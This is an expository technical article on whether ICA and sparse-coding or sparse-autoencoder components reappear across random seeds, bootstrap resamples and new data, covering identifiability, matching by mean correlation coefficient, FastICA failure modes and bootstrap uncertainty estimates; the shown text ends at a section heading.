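# Stability of ICA and sparse coding components across random seeds and data resamples

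## What ICA and sparse coding estimate, and when two runs agree

Independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse coding both describe each data point as a weighted sum of directions, which they learn from the data without labels. Neuroscientists use ICA to separate heartbeats and eye movements from brain activity in recordings made outside the skull. Language model researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are related to sparse coding, to break a network's internal activity into pieces that a person can interpret.

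Most of these algorithms start from random numbers, which are set by a seed. A second run (another complete fit) may return different directions if it uses a different seed or a slightly different sample of the data. Anyone who wants to interpret a direction will want to know whether another run would find it too. That question is hard to state precisely without knowing what the methods estimate and which differences between two results don't matter.

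### The ICA model

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, start from a room with two people speaking and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on the distances. In matrix form this is x = As, where s holds the sources, x holds the recordings and A is the mixing matrix. Their numerical example is

x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂
x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂

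When s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the microphones read −1 and 1. Anyone who knew A could invert it to recover the voices: s₁ = −0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂, and s₂ = 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. ICA has to find those weights without knowing A. Instead, it assumes that the sources are statistically independent, so that the value of one carries no information about the other.

A component is a column of A together with the activity of its source over the data. A component is genuine if it corresponds to a distinct source in the process that produced the data, in this case one of the speakers.

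Most ICA algorithms first whiten the recordings, transforming them so that each has variance one and no two are correlated. A common whitening transform is x̃ = EΛ^(−1/2)Eᵀx, where the columns of E are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix and Λ is the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues. The algorithm then only has to find an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This reduces the number of unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2, or from 400 to 190 for 20 signals.

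Whitening cannot determine the rotation angle, because white data stay white under any rotation. Hyvärinen's (2013) review, *Independent component analysis*, illustrates this with a dataset of four equally likely points: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, since if the first equals 1 the second must be 0. Rotating the data by 45 degrees moves the points to the corners of a square, at (±0.71, ±0.71). Each coordinate then takes either value with equal probability whatever the value of the other, so the two are independent. The covariance matrix is the same before and after the rotation, so an algorithm that uses only covariance cannot identify which orientation has independent coordinates.

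ICA chooses axes by non-Gaussianity, which is how far the distribution of the data along an axis departs from a Gaussian, or bell curve. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian, so a mixture of sources usually looks more Gaussian than the sources do. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore search for the projection that looks least Gaussian, which should be a source. One measure of non-Gaussianity is kurtosis, E[y⁴] − 3 for a variable y with mean zero and variance one, which is zero for a Gaussian. In the four-point data, rescaled to unit variance, kurtosis is −1 along the original axes and −2 along the turned ones, so an algorithm that maximises its absolute value correctly settles on the turned axes. The quantity that the algorithm optimises is called its contrast function. Because a few outliers can dominate the fourth power in kurtosis, Hyvärinen and Oja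 recommend functions that grow more slowly, such as the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine.

If the sources are Gaussian, the whitened data are spherically symmetric and the ICA objective has the same value at every rotation, so at most one source can be Gaussian. With independent, non-Gaussian sources and a square, invertible A, the model is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine the components uniquely except for their order, sign and scale. A run on finite data from a random start may still stop at a local optimum away from that solution.

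Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't need a random start. It finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to that one, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and they are unique up to sign as long as the variances differ. In *ICASSO*, Himberg and Hyvärinen contrast this with ICA, where most algorithms give different components across repeated runs.

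PCA has a unique solution, but that solution may not recover the sources. Suppose the two voices have unit variance. The covariance matrix of the recordings then has rows (13, 7) and (7, 5), and PCA always returns a first principal direction at about 30 degrees to the x₁ axis. This direction matches neither voice, because the columns of A lie at 45 and 18 degrees.

### Sparse coding and the sparse autoencoder

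Basic ICA finds as many components as the input has dimensions, while sparse coding can find more. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) examined this larger set as a possible account of how the visual cortex represents images. Sparse coding approximates each data point as x ≈ Da, where the dictionary D contains the components and a is the code for x.

An overcomplete dictionary offers many codes for the same point, so the method needs a rule for choosing, and the rule is to use few elements. Take two dimensions and three elements: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two elements, or 1.41 times the diagonal one. Sparse coding prefers the diagonal. In its usual form it minimises

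‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code (the L1 norm) and λ sets the price of activity. The two codes for (1, 1) cost 2λ and 1.41λ. When D is unknown, as it normally is, the algorithm alternates between fitting the codes and improving the dictionary. Lewicki and Sejnowski (2000), in *Learning Overcomplete Representations*, describe learning such a dictionary as a generalisation of ICA to more sources than mixtures, which is why the two methods belong in one discussion.

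Sparse coding is slow, because every new data point needs its own optimisation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains a network to guess the code in one step. In the standard version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder computes

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

and a decoder rebuilds the input as x̂ = Dz + b. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero; W, D, b and c are all learned. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which is the sparse coding objective with the encoder's output in place of the optimised code. Each column of D is a feature (some papers call it a latent).

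Researchers use the L1 penalty as a proxy for the number of active features, but it also shrinks every positive activation towards zero. Gao and colleagues replaced it with TopK, an activation function that keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest. The loss is then reconstruction error alone, and k sets the sparsity directly. They used this method to train an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations.

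*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the SAE encoder as giving up some precision in the codes to save a large amount of computation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that the usual encoder, which is nearly linear, is not expressive enough to learn the usual sparse coding solutions, which are the ones for which practical identifiability theory exists. A guarantee proved for sparse coding therefore does not automatically apply to an SAE, even though the two objectives look almost alike.

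### Order, sign and scale

Two runs can agree completely and still return different numbers. In the microphone example, the recordings x stay exactly the same if the columns (2, 2) and (3, 1) of A are replaced with (−3, −1) and (4, 4), and the sources s₁ and s₂ with −s₂ and s₁/2, so x can't be used to choose between the two answers. The new answer swaps the speakers, turns one waveform upside down and halves the other. ICA programs usually fix the scale by giving each source unit variance, but order and sign remain arbitrary.

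Scale and sign are less free in an SAE. Without a constraint, training could halve all the activations and double the decoder columns, which would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this problem and the usual fix of holding each decoder column at length one. Sign is mostly settled too, because ReLU allows only non-negative activations, so a feature pointing along d cannot replace one pointing along −d. Order remains free. As Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, permuting the features of a trained SAE, encoder and decoder together, may make its weights look very different without changing the function it computes.

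Feature 17 of one run therefore has no special relation to feature 17 of another. Before comparing runs one has to match them.

### Matching two runs

Matching components requires a measure of similarity. Himberg and Hyvärinen use the absolute correlation between the activities of two components over the data. If W now holds the unmixing weights from all runs, one component per row, and Σ is the covariance of the data, the correlations are the entries of WΣWᵀ. Taking absolute values removes the arbitrary sign. SAE researchers more often compare the directions of two decoder columns, using the cosine of the angle between them.

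The two measures can differ widely. In the microphone example, the columns (2, 2) and (3, 1) have a cosine of 0.89, although the two voices have a correlation of zero. This can happen because unrelated sources can still reach the sensors in similar proportions. A similarity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it compares activities or directions.

The simplest matching rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other run. Suppose two small SAEs have three features each, with these absolute cosines (the numbers are invented):

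| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| a₂ | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| a₃ | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The score for these two dictionaries depends on which one comes first. Matching each row to its best column pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, and a₃ with b₂. The average is 0.90, which suggests excellent agreement even though b₃ is left unmatched. Matching each column to its best row lowers the average to 0.68, because b₃ has no good counterpart in the first run.

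One-to-one matching uses each component only once. Of the six possible pairings, the best matches a₁ to b₁, a₂ to b₃ and a₃ to b₂, for a total of 2.00 and an average of 0.67. Here a₂ gets only its third-best match, because pairing its second-best, b₂, with a₃ adds far more to the total. With thousands of features, there are too many pairings to list, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently.

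The average after this matching is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took over from the ICA literature for use on SAEs. For dictionaries A and B with columns aᵢ and bⱼ,

MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max over M of Σ |⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bⱼ‖)

where n is the size of the smaller dictionary, M ranges over all one-to-one matchings of n pairs, and the sum runs over the pairs (i, j) in M. Dividing by the lengths removes scale, the absolute value removes sign, and the maximum removes order. A value of 1 means that the dictionaries agree in everything the matching can test. Song and colleagues compute the score between two runs, and also, on synthetic data, between a run and the dictionary that generated the data.

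The MCC is an average, so 0.67 may mean two good matches and one failure, as above, or three mediocre matches. Unrelated dictionaries score above zero because the matching picks out chance resemblances. For SAEs, taking the absolute value can inflate the score, because it counts d and −d as a perfect match even though the two features respond to opposite things.

If ICA components are uncorrelated within each run and similarity is measured by correlation, two components from one run cannot both have correlations above 0.71 with the same component from another, because their squared correlations with it sum to at most one. Overcomplete dictionaries have no such limit, but Paulo and Belrose found that the two matching rules gave the same similarity for the vast majority of SAE features. They prefer one-to-one matching on principle, and they count a feature as shared only if the encoder and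 decoder weights both match it to the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. This cutoff is a convention, and any percentage of "shared" features depends on it.

### New seed, resampled data, new data

Agreement between runs also depends on what the experimenter changed, and people often use "stable" or "reproducible" for quite different experiments.

Changing the seed while keeping the same data tests algorithmic stability. Only the random choices differ, so disagreement between runs points to the search procedure. What the seed controls still needs to be stated, because in many training programs it also sets the order of the data. Paulo and Belrose kept that order fixed and changed only the starting weights. This kind of test does not measure sampling error. For example, PCA returns the same components for every seed on any dataset whose component variances differ, including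 a finite sample of pure noise.

Resampling the data tests statistical stability, usually with the bootstrap. In *Estimating the Reliability of ICA Projections*, Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues describe drawing N points at random, with replacement, from a dataset of N points. Some points appear several times in the resulting bootstrap sample, and for large N about 37 percent don't appear at all. Fitting the model to many such samples gives an idea of how much the result would have changed if the data had been slightly different. This only approximates collecting more data, because two bootstrap samples share about 40 percent of the original points and neither contains any new ones.

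Himberg and Hyvärinen's software can change the starting point, the bootstrap sample, or both. Changing both is the more demanding test, but if a component then fails to reappear, one cannot tell from that result alone whether the search or the sample was the cause. Resampling with a fixed starting point does not cleanly separate the two causes either, because a small change in the data can lead the algorithm from the same starting point to a different optimum.

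New data means observations that the first run did not use, such as another recording session or another person. Hyvärinen recommends analysing separate datasets, partly because they permit a formal significance test, which he considers difficult to get from the bootstrap. Someone with a single dataset can split it into two or more parts. The parts share no data points, but they come from the same equipment and subject, so a faulty sensor can produce the same component in each. If a component does not reappear in a second subject, the result is harder to interpret, because the component may have been an accident of the first recording or may be real but absent from the second person's brain.

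## Why repeated runs return different components

Himberg and Hyvärinen give three possible reasons why two runs may still disagree after matching. The algorithm may stop at a solution much worse than the best one. The data may not follow the ICA model, in which case many different solutions can be equally good. Even if the data follow the model exactly, a finite sample gives only an approximate answer, which changes from one sample to the next.

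### Two sources and one angle

After whitening, two-source ICA has one unknown left, the rotation angle. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent sources with variance one and kurtoses k₁ and k₂. The projection at angle t from the first source is y = s₁ cos t + s₂ sin t, which also has variance one. For variables of any variance, kurtosis is E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])². In this form the kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its kurtosis by c⁴. Hyvärinen and Oja use these two rules to get

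kurt(y) = k₁ cos⁴ t + k₂ sin⁴ t

The shape of this curve depends on the sources:

| Angle t | k₁ = k₂ = 3 | k₁ = 3, k₂ = 0 | k₁ = k₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 30° | 1.88 | 1.69 | 0 |
| 45° | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60° | 1.88 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 90° | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

The Laplace distribution, for example, has a sharp peak, heavy tails and a kurtosis of 3. With two such sources, kurtosis is 3 along each source and falls to 1.5 halfway between them, so the axes can be determined from the data. An algorithm that increases kurtosis at each step ends at s₁ if it starts closer to s₁, and at s₂ if it starts closer to s₂. Runs from these two starting points reach different local maxima, but their results differ only in which source comes first. Hyvärinen and Oja count 2n such maxima for n sources, because each source can appear with either sign.

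If s₂ is Gaussian, its kurtosis is zero and the curve has one peak, at s₁. That peak still determines both components, because the second must be at a right angle to the first. If both sources are Gaussian, the curve is flat and every rotation is equally good.

The kurtosis curve can be flat even when the sources aren't Gaussian, because some non-Gaussian distributions also have zero kurtosis. Hyvärinen and Oja consider these distributions very rare. A different contrast function could still separate such sources.

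### Runs that stop in the wrong place

The curve for k₁ = k₂ = 3 is flat at 45 degrees as well as at its peaks, so an algorithm at exactly that angle has no slope to follow. Its two components would be (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, equal mixtures of the sources, with kurtoses that add up to 3 instead of 6. A random start will almost never be at exactly 45 degrees, but it may be close. At 44 degrees the slope is only 8 percent of its value at 30 degrees, so the first updates are small, and an algorithm that stops when its updates become small may stop too early.

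FastICA, a popular ICA algorithm that repeats an update rule until its estimate settles, can return different components from different random starts. Tichavský, Koldovský and Oja (2006), in *Performance Analysis of the FastICA Algorithm and Cramér–Rao Bounds*, examined the symmetric version, which updates all components together and then restores the right angles between them. Out of 10,000 random starts, between 1 and 100 typically failed, depending on the number of sources, the stopping rule and the amount of data. The failed solutions contained pairs of components about halfway between two true sources. These solutions are saddle points of the contrast function that FastICA optimizes, where the function has a minimum in one direction and a maximum in another.

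To correct failed runs, Tichavský and colleagues compute the sum and difference of every pair of estimated components, each divided by √2, and switch to the new pair if it has a better contrast value. The algorithm then needs one or two more updates to converge. They tested this check on two to five uniformly distributed sources, and counted a run as failed if any component contained less than twice as much power from its own source as from all the others combined. With the check, none of the 10,000 trials failed, except for a few with the shortest recordings, which had 200 points.

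A failure rate of one percent or less would explain very little disagreement between runs. But these simulations had at most five sources and data that followed the model exactly, while brain recordings have more sources and do not follow the model exactly.

In *A study of the fixed points and spurious solutions*, Wei (2014) argues that saddle points are only part of the problem. He analyses one-unit FastICA, which extracts one component at a time. A fixed point is a direction that the update rule leaves unchanged, apart from sign. Some fixed points are wrong directions that don't attract nearby estimates. A run that starts close to one will eventually move away, unless the stopping rule ends it first. Wei calls stopping there false convergence and recommends a stricter stopping rule.

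Other wrong directions attract nearby estimates, and a stricter rule can't prevent this. Wei found such directions for certain sources whose distributions have two unequal peaks, when the contrast function was the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine or a Gaussian-shaped function. With kurtosis, only the true sources attract estimates. The usual advice is to avoid kurtosis because it is sensitive to outliers, but the functions that handle outliers better can be less reliable for two-peaked sources.

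Repeating the fit on the same data with new seeds and comparing the contrast values tests for a stuck run, which usually has a clearly worse value than the others. However, Wei shows that a wrong direction can be the global optimum of the contrast function. Every seed may then lead to the same wrong component, so choosing the run with the best value would still select it. Changing the contrast function is a better check in that case.

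When an algorithm extracts components one at a time, an error in one can also spread to later ones in the same run, because each new component must be uncorrelated with those already found. Wei describes this as the common drawback of sequential methods, especially when there are many components. The symmetric version avoids this problem.

### Data that leave the axes free

Even a perfect search would return arbitrary components for two Gaussian sources. Comon (1994) proved in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* that ICA can recover all the independent sources only if at most one of them is Gaussian.

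Comon's proof relies on a theorem about sums of independent variables. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* gives a simpler one, based on the second derivatives of the logarithm of the density. For two whitened sources with smooth, positive densities p₁ and p₂, the idea fits into a few lines. Let h₁(s₁) and h₂(s₂) be the second derivatives of log p₁ and log p₂. The joint density is the product of p₁ and p₂, so its logarithm is a sum, and the matrix of second derivatives has h₁ and h₂ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Turning the axes by t changes the off-diagonal entry, up to sign, to

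(h₁(s₁) − h₂(s₂)) sin t cos t

If the turned coordinates are also independent, this entry must be zero at every point. Unless t is a multiple of 90 degrees, h₁(s₁) must then equal h₂(s₂) for every combination of s₁ and s₂, which is possible only if h₁ and h₂ are the same constant. A density whose logarithm has a constant second derivative is Gaussian, so two different sets of axes can both have independent coordinates only if both sources are Gaussian.

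With more sources, some components can be unique while others are not. Suppose the first of three whitened sources has kurtosis 3 and the other two are Gaussian. A projection with weights z₁, z₂ and z₃ on the sources, where the squares of the weights sum to one, has kurtosis 3z₁⁴. This is largest at the first source, so ICA can find it. The other two components must then lie in the plane perpendicular to it, where every pair of perpendicular axes fits the data equally well.

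Two runs can agree completely about the plane and still report different components. Suppose that the columns of U are the two directions from the first run. The second run returns U′ = UR, where R is a rotation. The matrix that projects data onto the plane is UUᵀ in the first run, and in the second

U′U′ᵀ = URRᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ

so the two runs describe the same subspace. If the rotation is 45 degrees, though, each component has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with both components of the other run. One-to-one matching would record two mediocre matches. The squared correlations are more informative. They sum to one for each component, so the other run's pair accounts for the whole of it. Resampling can detect such subspaces too, as the next section explains.

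Gaussian sources are the textbook case, but dependent sources can leave the axes undetermined too. Suppose two signals are Gaussian at any moment, but a shared volume control sets both variances to 0.5 half the time and to 1.5 the other half. Each signal then has variance one overall and a kurtosis of 0.75, so neither is Gaussian. Comon's condition still doesn't apply, because the signals are not independent. A large value in one makes a large value in the other more likely. At any moment the pair has the same distribution in every direction, so the kurtosis is 0.75 at every angle.

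The mixing matrix may also change during a recording. For example, two Laplace sources might lie along one pair of axes in the first half and, because an electrode has moved, along axes turned by 45 degrees in the second. Either half alone would identify its own axes. Over the whole recording, however, the excess kurtosis averages to 2.25 in every direction, so it favors no set of axes. Another contrast function might favor some axes over others, but turning them by 45 degrees only swaps the roles of the two halves, so any optimal set has an equally good one 45 degrees away. Runs from different seeds could end at either.

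Hyvärinen and Oja point out that when the ICA model does not hold, the algorithm still returns non-Gaussian projections of the data. These projections may be useful for finding structure, but they need not correspond to sources, and the output does not show that the model has failed.

When the sources are Gaussian, the contrast is in principle equal in every direction, so different seeds return different components with equal contrast values. In a finite sample, the contrast is never exactly flat. The standard error of a kurtosis estimate for Gaussian data is about √(24/N), or 0.15 for 1,000 points, so chance creates small peaks. With two sources, there may be only one highest peak, and every seed may lead to it, which makes the components look stable. Bootstrap samples have peaks in other places, so resampling reveals the instability. With many components, there are more chance peaks that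 different seeds can reach.

Extra information can fix axes that the basic method leaves free. Bi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Is a Riesz Energy*, study Gaussian sources whose variances change from one recording to another. Suppose that one source has variance 1.5 in the first recording and 0.5 in the second, while the other source has the reverse. Within each recording, the data are no longer equally spread in all directions, and the directions of greatest and least variance are the sources. For two sources, the information about the angle per data point is

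S = average over recordings of (p₁ − p₂)² / (p₁p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the variances in a recording. In a large sample of n points, the typical error of the best estimate is about √(1/(nS)) radians. Here S is 1.33, which gives an error of 1.6 degrees for 1,000 points. If the variances were only 1.1 and 0.9, S would be 0.04 and the error 9 degrees. If both sources changed in the same way, S would be zero and the axes would be free again.

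### Sampling error when the model is right

The 9-degree error occurs even though the model is correct and the axes are identifiable. Ordinary ICA also has errors under these conditions, because even an algorithm that always finds the global maximum of the contrast function finds it for the sample, and that maximum usually differs slightly from the true direction.

For FastICA, Tichavský and colleagues derived the size of this error, assuming a long recording and a good starting point. They measure it by the signal-to-interference ratio, which is the power a component takes from its own source divided by the power it takes from the others. Ten times as much data raises the ratio tenfold, or by 10 decibels. With two sources, this makes the angle between the component and the true direction about three times smaller. For example, the angle is 5.7 degrees at a ratio of 100 and 1.8 degrees at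 a ratio of 1,000.

The error depends on the source distributions and the contrast function, but not on the mixing matrix. In the noise-free model, moving the two microphones closer together would make the recordings more alike without making the voices harder to separate. Real microphones add noise, so their positions do affect how hard the voices are to separate.

Nearly Gaussian sources need the most data. If k₁ = k₂ = 0.3, the kurtosis curve falls from 0.3 at each source to 0.15 halfway between them. With 1,000 points, this drop is about as large as the standard error of a kurtosis estimate, so the highest point could be almost anywhere. With 100,000 points, the standard error is ten times smaller and the peak stands out. Bi and colleagues cite a result by Auddy and Yuan that, for d non-Gaussian sources and n data points, the best achievable squared angle error is proportional to d/n.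 Doubling the number of sources therefore also requires about twice as much data for the same accuracy.

Bootstrap samples and new data reveal sampling error, which new seeds do not. But components also scatter across these samples when the data don't determine the axes, as in a plane spanned by two Gaussian sources. The scatter alone therefore doesn't show whether the axes are impossible to identify or just hard to estimate. Collecting more data distinguishes the two cases, because the scatter shrinks if the axes are identifiable. If the sources are exactly Gaussian, the angle of the axes within the plane stays arbitrary, even with a million points.

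### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Comon's condition applies only when there are at least as many recordings as sources. In *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, Wang and Seigal (2024) derive a different condition for when sources outnumber recordings. Sparse coding relies on the codes being sparse and doesn't require them to be non-Gaussian.

A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. A dictionary A satisfies the spark condition at level k if two different k-sparse codes never produce the same data point, so that Af = Af′ implies f = f′ for all k-sparse f and f′. The difference between two such codes has up to 2k non-zero entries, so the condition requires every set of 2k columns of A to be linearly independent. The dictionary from the previous section, with elements (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), meets the condition for k = 1 because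 no two elements are parallel. It fails for k = 2 because (1, 1) is both the sum of the first two elements and a multiple of the third.

The spark condition guarantees unique codes when the dictionary is known. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that with enough suitable data it also guarantees a unique dictionary. For d elements, there is a set of

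N = k · C(d, k)²

k-sparse codes with the following property, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from d. If A satisfies the spark condition, then any other dictionary of d elements that reproduces the resulting N points exactly, using k-sparse codes, is the same as A up to order and scale (including sign).

The proof is simplest for k = 1, where each data point is a multiple of one column. If every column is used at least once, the points lie on d different lines. Another dictionary with d columns can represent each point with a single column only if it has a column along each line.

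For k = 2, each point lies in a plane spanned by two columns of A. There are C(d, 2) such planes, and the data contain 2 · C(d, 2) points in each, no two of them on the same line through the origin. A second dictionary also has only C(d, 2) planes, so at least two points from each original plane must fall into the same new plane. Those two points span a plane, so the old and new planes are the same. The plane through a₁ and a₂ meets the plane through a₁ and a₃ only along a₁, so both dictionaries must contain that direction. The same argument applies to every other column.

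ICA cannot determine the directions of two Gaussian sources within the plane they span, because no other plane crosses it. In sparse coding, overlapping planes fix the directions where they cross, but directions without such crossings can remain undetermined. For example, if a₁ and a₂ are active only together, another pair of directions in the same plane can replace them without using more elements for any data point. An L1 penalty or a ban on negative activations may narrow the choice, but the number of active elements alone cannot determine which pair is correct.

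Song and colleagues adapted the theorem to sparse autoencoders. In their first synthetic test, the true dictionary had 16 elements in eight dimensions and each data point used three of them. There are 560 ways to choose three elements from 16, so 3 × 560² = 940,800 points are sufficient under the theorem. A TopK autoencoder came close to recovering the dictionary from only 50,000 points, so the theorem's number is far more than necessary.

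Hillar and Sommer's results for random codes are closer to this experiment. If every choice of k elements appears k + 1 times with random weights, then (k + 1) · C(d, k) points are enough with probability one, which is 2,240 points for the same dictionary. If the choices are also random, dividing this number by β gives a sample size that is enough with probability at least 1 − β. For β = 0.05 that is 44,800 points, slightly fewer than the 50,000 that Song and colleagues used. Even this bound is generous, since each of the 560 combinations appears about 89 times on average in their sample, and the first result requires only four.

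Song and colleagues require both dictionaries to satisfy the spark condition, whereas Hillar and Sommer require it only of the dictionary that generated the data. Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK autoencoder encourages all the theorem's conditions to hold. TopK keeps the codes k-sparse, and the loss pushes the reconstruction error towards zero. They also expect the encoder E to learn to recover a code f from the point Af, so that E(Af) = f. If this held for all k-sparse codes, the spark condition would follow, because Af = Af′ would imply f = E(Af) = E(Af′) = f′.

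But training only encourages these properties and doesn't guarantee them. The theorem assumes zero error, while autoencoders trained on language models leave part of the activity unexplained. Training also tests the encoder only on the k-sparse codes that occur, not on every possible one. Small errors may be harmless, since Hillar and Sommer cite experiments in which dictionary learning succeeded despite measurement errors, and they expected a version of the theorem to hold for noisy data. It is less clear what happens when the data contain structure that no sparse combination of d directions can describe.

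The number of combinations is a more serious obstacle. Song and colleagues also trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on 500 million tokens of text. Even if only three features were active at a time, covering every combination four times would take about 2.9 trillion data points, and with more active features the number grows rapidly. Some features in language are also much more common than others, so some combinations appear constantly and most never appear. The dictionary could still be unique, since the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

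Nobody knows the right dictionary size either. The theorem compares two dictionaries with the same number of columns. If an autoencoder has more features than the data need, several learned features may match one true feature about equally well, and different runs may keep different ones. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity. If the autoencoder has too few features, it has to leave out or merge some true features, and runs may differ in which ones they leave out or merge.

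### Why training can miss a unique optimum

A unique dictionary is of little use if training doesn't find it. Hillar and Sommer leave open whether training will find it, and they note that dictionary learning is typically non-convex. A convex function has no poor local minima, because its value halfway between two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points.

The arbitrary order of the dictionary elements is enough to make the sparse coding objective non-convex. Take the data points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a dictionary with these two points as its columns. Swapping the columns, along with the entries of each code, gives a second perfect solution. Averaging the two solutions makes both columns and both codes (0.5, 0.5), so the reconstruction of each point is also (0.5, 0.5). This average is worse than either solution because its reconstruction is wrong and its sparsity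 penalty is no lower.

Non-convexity makes poor local minima possible, even in three dimensions. Suppose the data points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the dictionary has three elements of length one, with k = 1. By the theorem, the only perfect dictionary consists of the three data points. Now suppose training reaches a dictionary where two elements are both (1, 0, 0) and the third is (0, 0.71, 0.71). The first data point has no error, but the other two share the third element and have a squared error of 0.5 each, for a total of 1.

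No small change to this solution reduces the total error. Moving one of the duplicates slightly has no effect, because the third element is still a much better match for the two poorly fitted points. Turning the third element towards (0, 1, 0) reduces one error by exactly as much as it increases the other. The total would fall to zero if a duplicate moved all the way to one of the two points and the third element moved to the other, but an algorithm that only takes small steps downhill won't begin that move. Random noise in the updates might eventually move it out of this solution.

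A different seed might produce a different pair of merged points, or the perfect dictionary, so repeated runs on the same data would disagree. We could identify the stuck runs by their loss, because they have an error of 1 and the best run has zero. With real activations, every run leaves some error and nobody knows the lowest possible value, so comparing losses can show that one run is worse than another, but not that the better run has reached the optimum.

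## Estimating each component's uncertainty by resampling

Comparing losses can reveal a stuck run, but it gives no error bar for an individual component. Some components can be far more certain than others, as in the earlier example with one non-Gaussian source and two Gaussian ones. To measure each component's uncertainty, Meinecke and colleagues proposed running ICA once, repeating it on bootstrap samples, and recording how far each component moves.

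### From bootstrap samples to angles

The method has five steps:

1. Run ICA on the full data to get the unmixing matrix W and the separated signals y = Wx.
2. Draw bootstrap samples from y and whiten each of them.
3. Run the same algorithm on each sample. Since the sample is white, the result is a rotation.
4. Describe each rotation by one angle per pair of components, and compute the variance of each angle over the samples.
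5. Give each component the largest variance among the angles that involve it.

If αᵢⱼ is the angle by which components i and j turn in the plane they span, the uncertainty of component i is

Uᵢ = maxⱼ Var(αᵢⱼ)

The variance is in squared radians, so an uncertainty of 0.01 means a typical angle of 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. For comparison, suppose the data don't constrain how two components' axes are rotated. Any rotation is within 45 degrees of one that only changes the axes' order and signs. If the remaining angle is equally likely to be anywhere between −45 and 45 degrees, its variance is 0.21.

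One reason to resample the separated signals rather than the original recordings is that ICA components have arbitrary order and sign. Separating already separated signals should change almost nothing, so component 3 of the new run normally corresponds to component 3 of the old one.

The other reason is that rotations in three or more dimensions don't commute. Turning a book 90 degrees about a vertical axis and then 90 degrees about a horizontal one leaves it in a different orientation than making the same turns in reverse order. Subtracting the angles of two large rotations therefore doesn't give the rotation that leads from one to the other. The order hardly matters for small rotations. With two turns of 0.1 radians in different planes, it changes the result by only about 0.01.

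Using the largest variance as a component's uncertainty can understate how far the component turns when there are many components. For small angles, the squared angle between a component's old and new directions is about the sum of its squared pairwise angles. With 23 components, each has 22 pairwise angles. If every angle has a variance of 0.01 squared radians, the largest variance is also 0.01, which suggests a turn of 5.7 degrees, but the component typically turns by about 27 degrees.

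### Resampling a time series

Drawing individual points at random works if the algorithm ignores their order. JADE, one of the two algorithms that Meinecke and colleagues tested, ignores order. It uses fourth-order statistics, which extend kurtosis to several variables. The other algorithm, TDSEP, depends on order because it uses the covariances between the signals at one time and the signals a few steps later.

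Suppose one source has a correlation of 0.9 with itself one step later and another has a correlation of 0.2. With the axes along the sources, the matrix of lagged covariances has 0.9 and 0.2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rotating the axes by an angle t makes the off-diagonal entry (0.9 − 0.2) sin t cos t, up to sign, so it is zero only when the axes lie along the sources. TDSEP searches for axes that make these matrices as diagonal as possible across many lags at once. It can separate two Gaussian sources if their correlations over time differ, but not two white noise signals, whatever their distributions, because their lagged covariances are all zero.

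A shuffled bootstrap sample would destroy the correlations that TDSEP needs. Meinecke and colleagues therefore leave the recording in order and give each time point a weight aₜ, the number of times it appears in the bootstrap sample. The lagged covariance becomes

Cᵢⱼ(τ) = (1/N) Σ aₜ xᵢ(t) xⱼ(t + τ)

where the sum runs over t. Each point keeps its true successor, and only the weight of the pair changes. Since the weights average one, the result equals the ordinary lagged covariance on average.

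The spread of these estimates is less trustworthy than their average. In a slowly changing signal, neighbouring products are almost the same, so 1,000 of them hold less information than 1,000 independent ones. The bootstrap treats them as independent, so it can make the estimate look too precise. Meinecke and colleagues derived an upper bound on this discrepancy for signals whose correlations decay exponentially, and the discrepancy in their experiments was usually much smaller than the bound.

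### Tests with known sources

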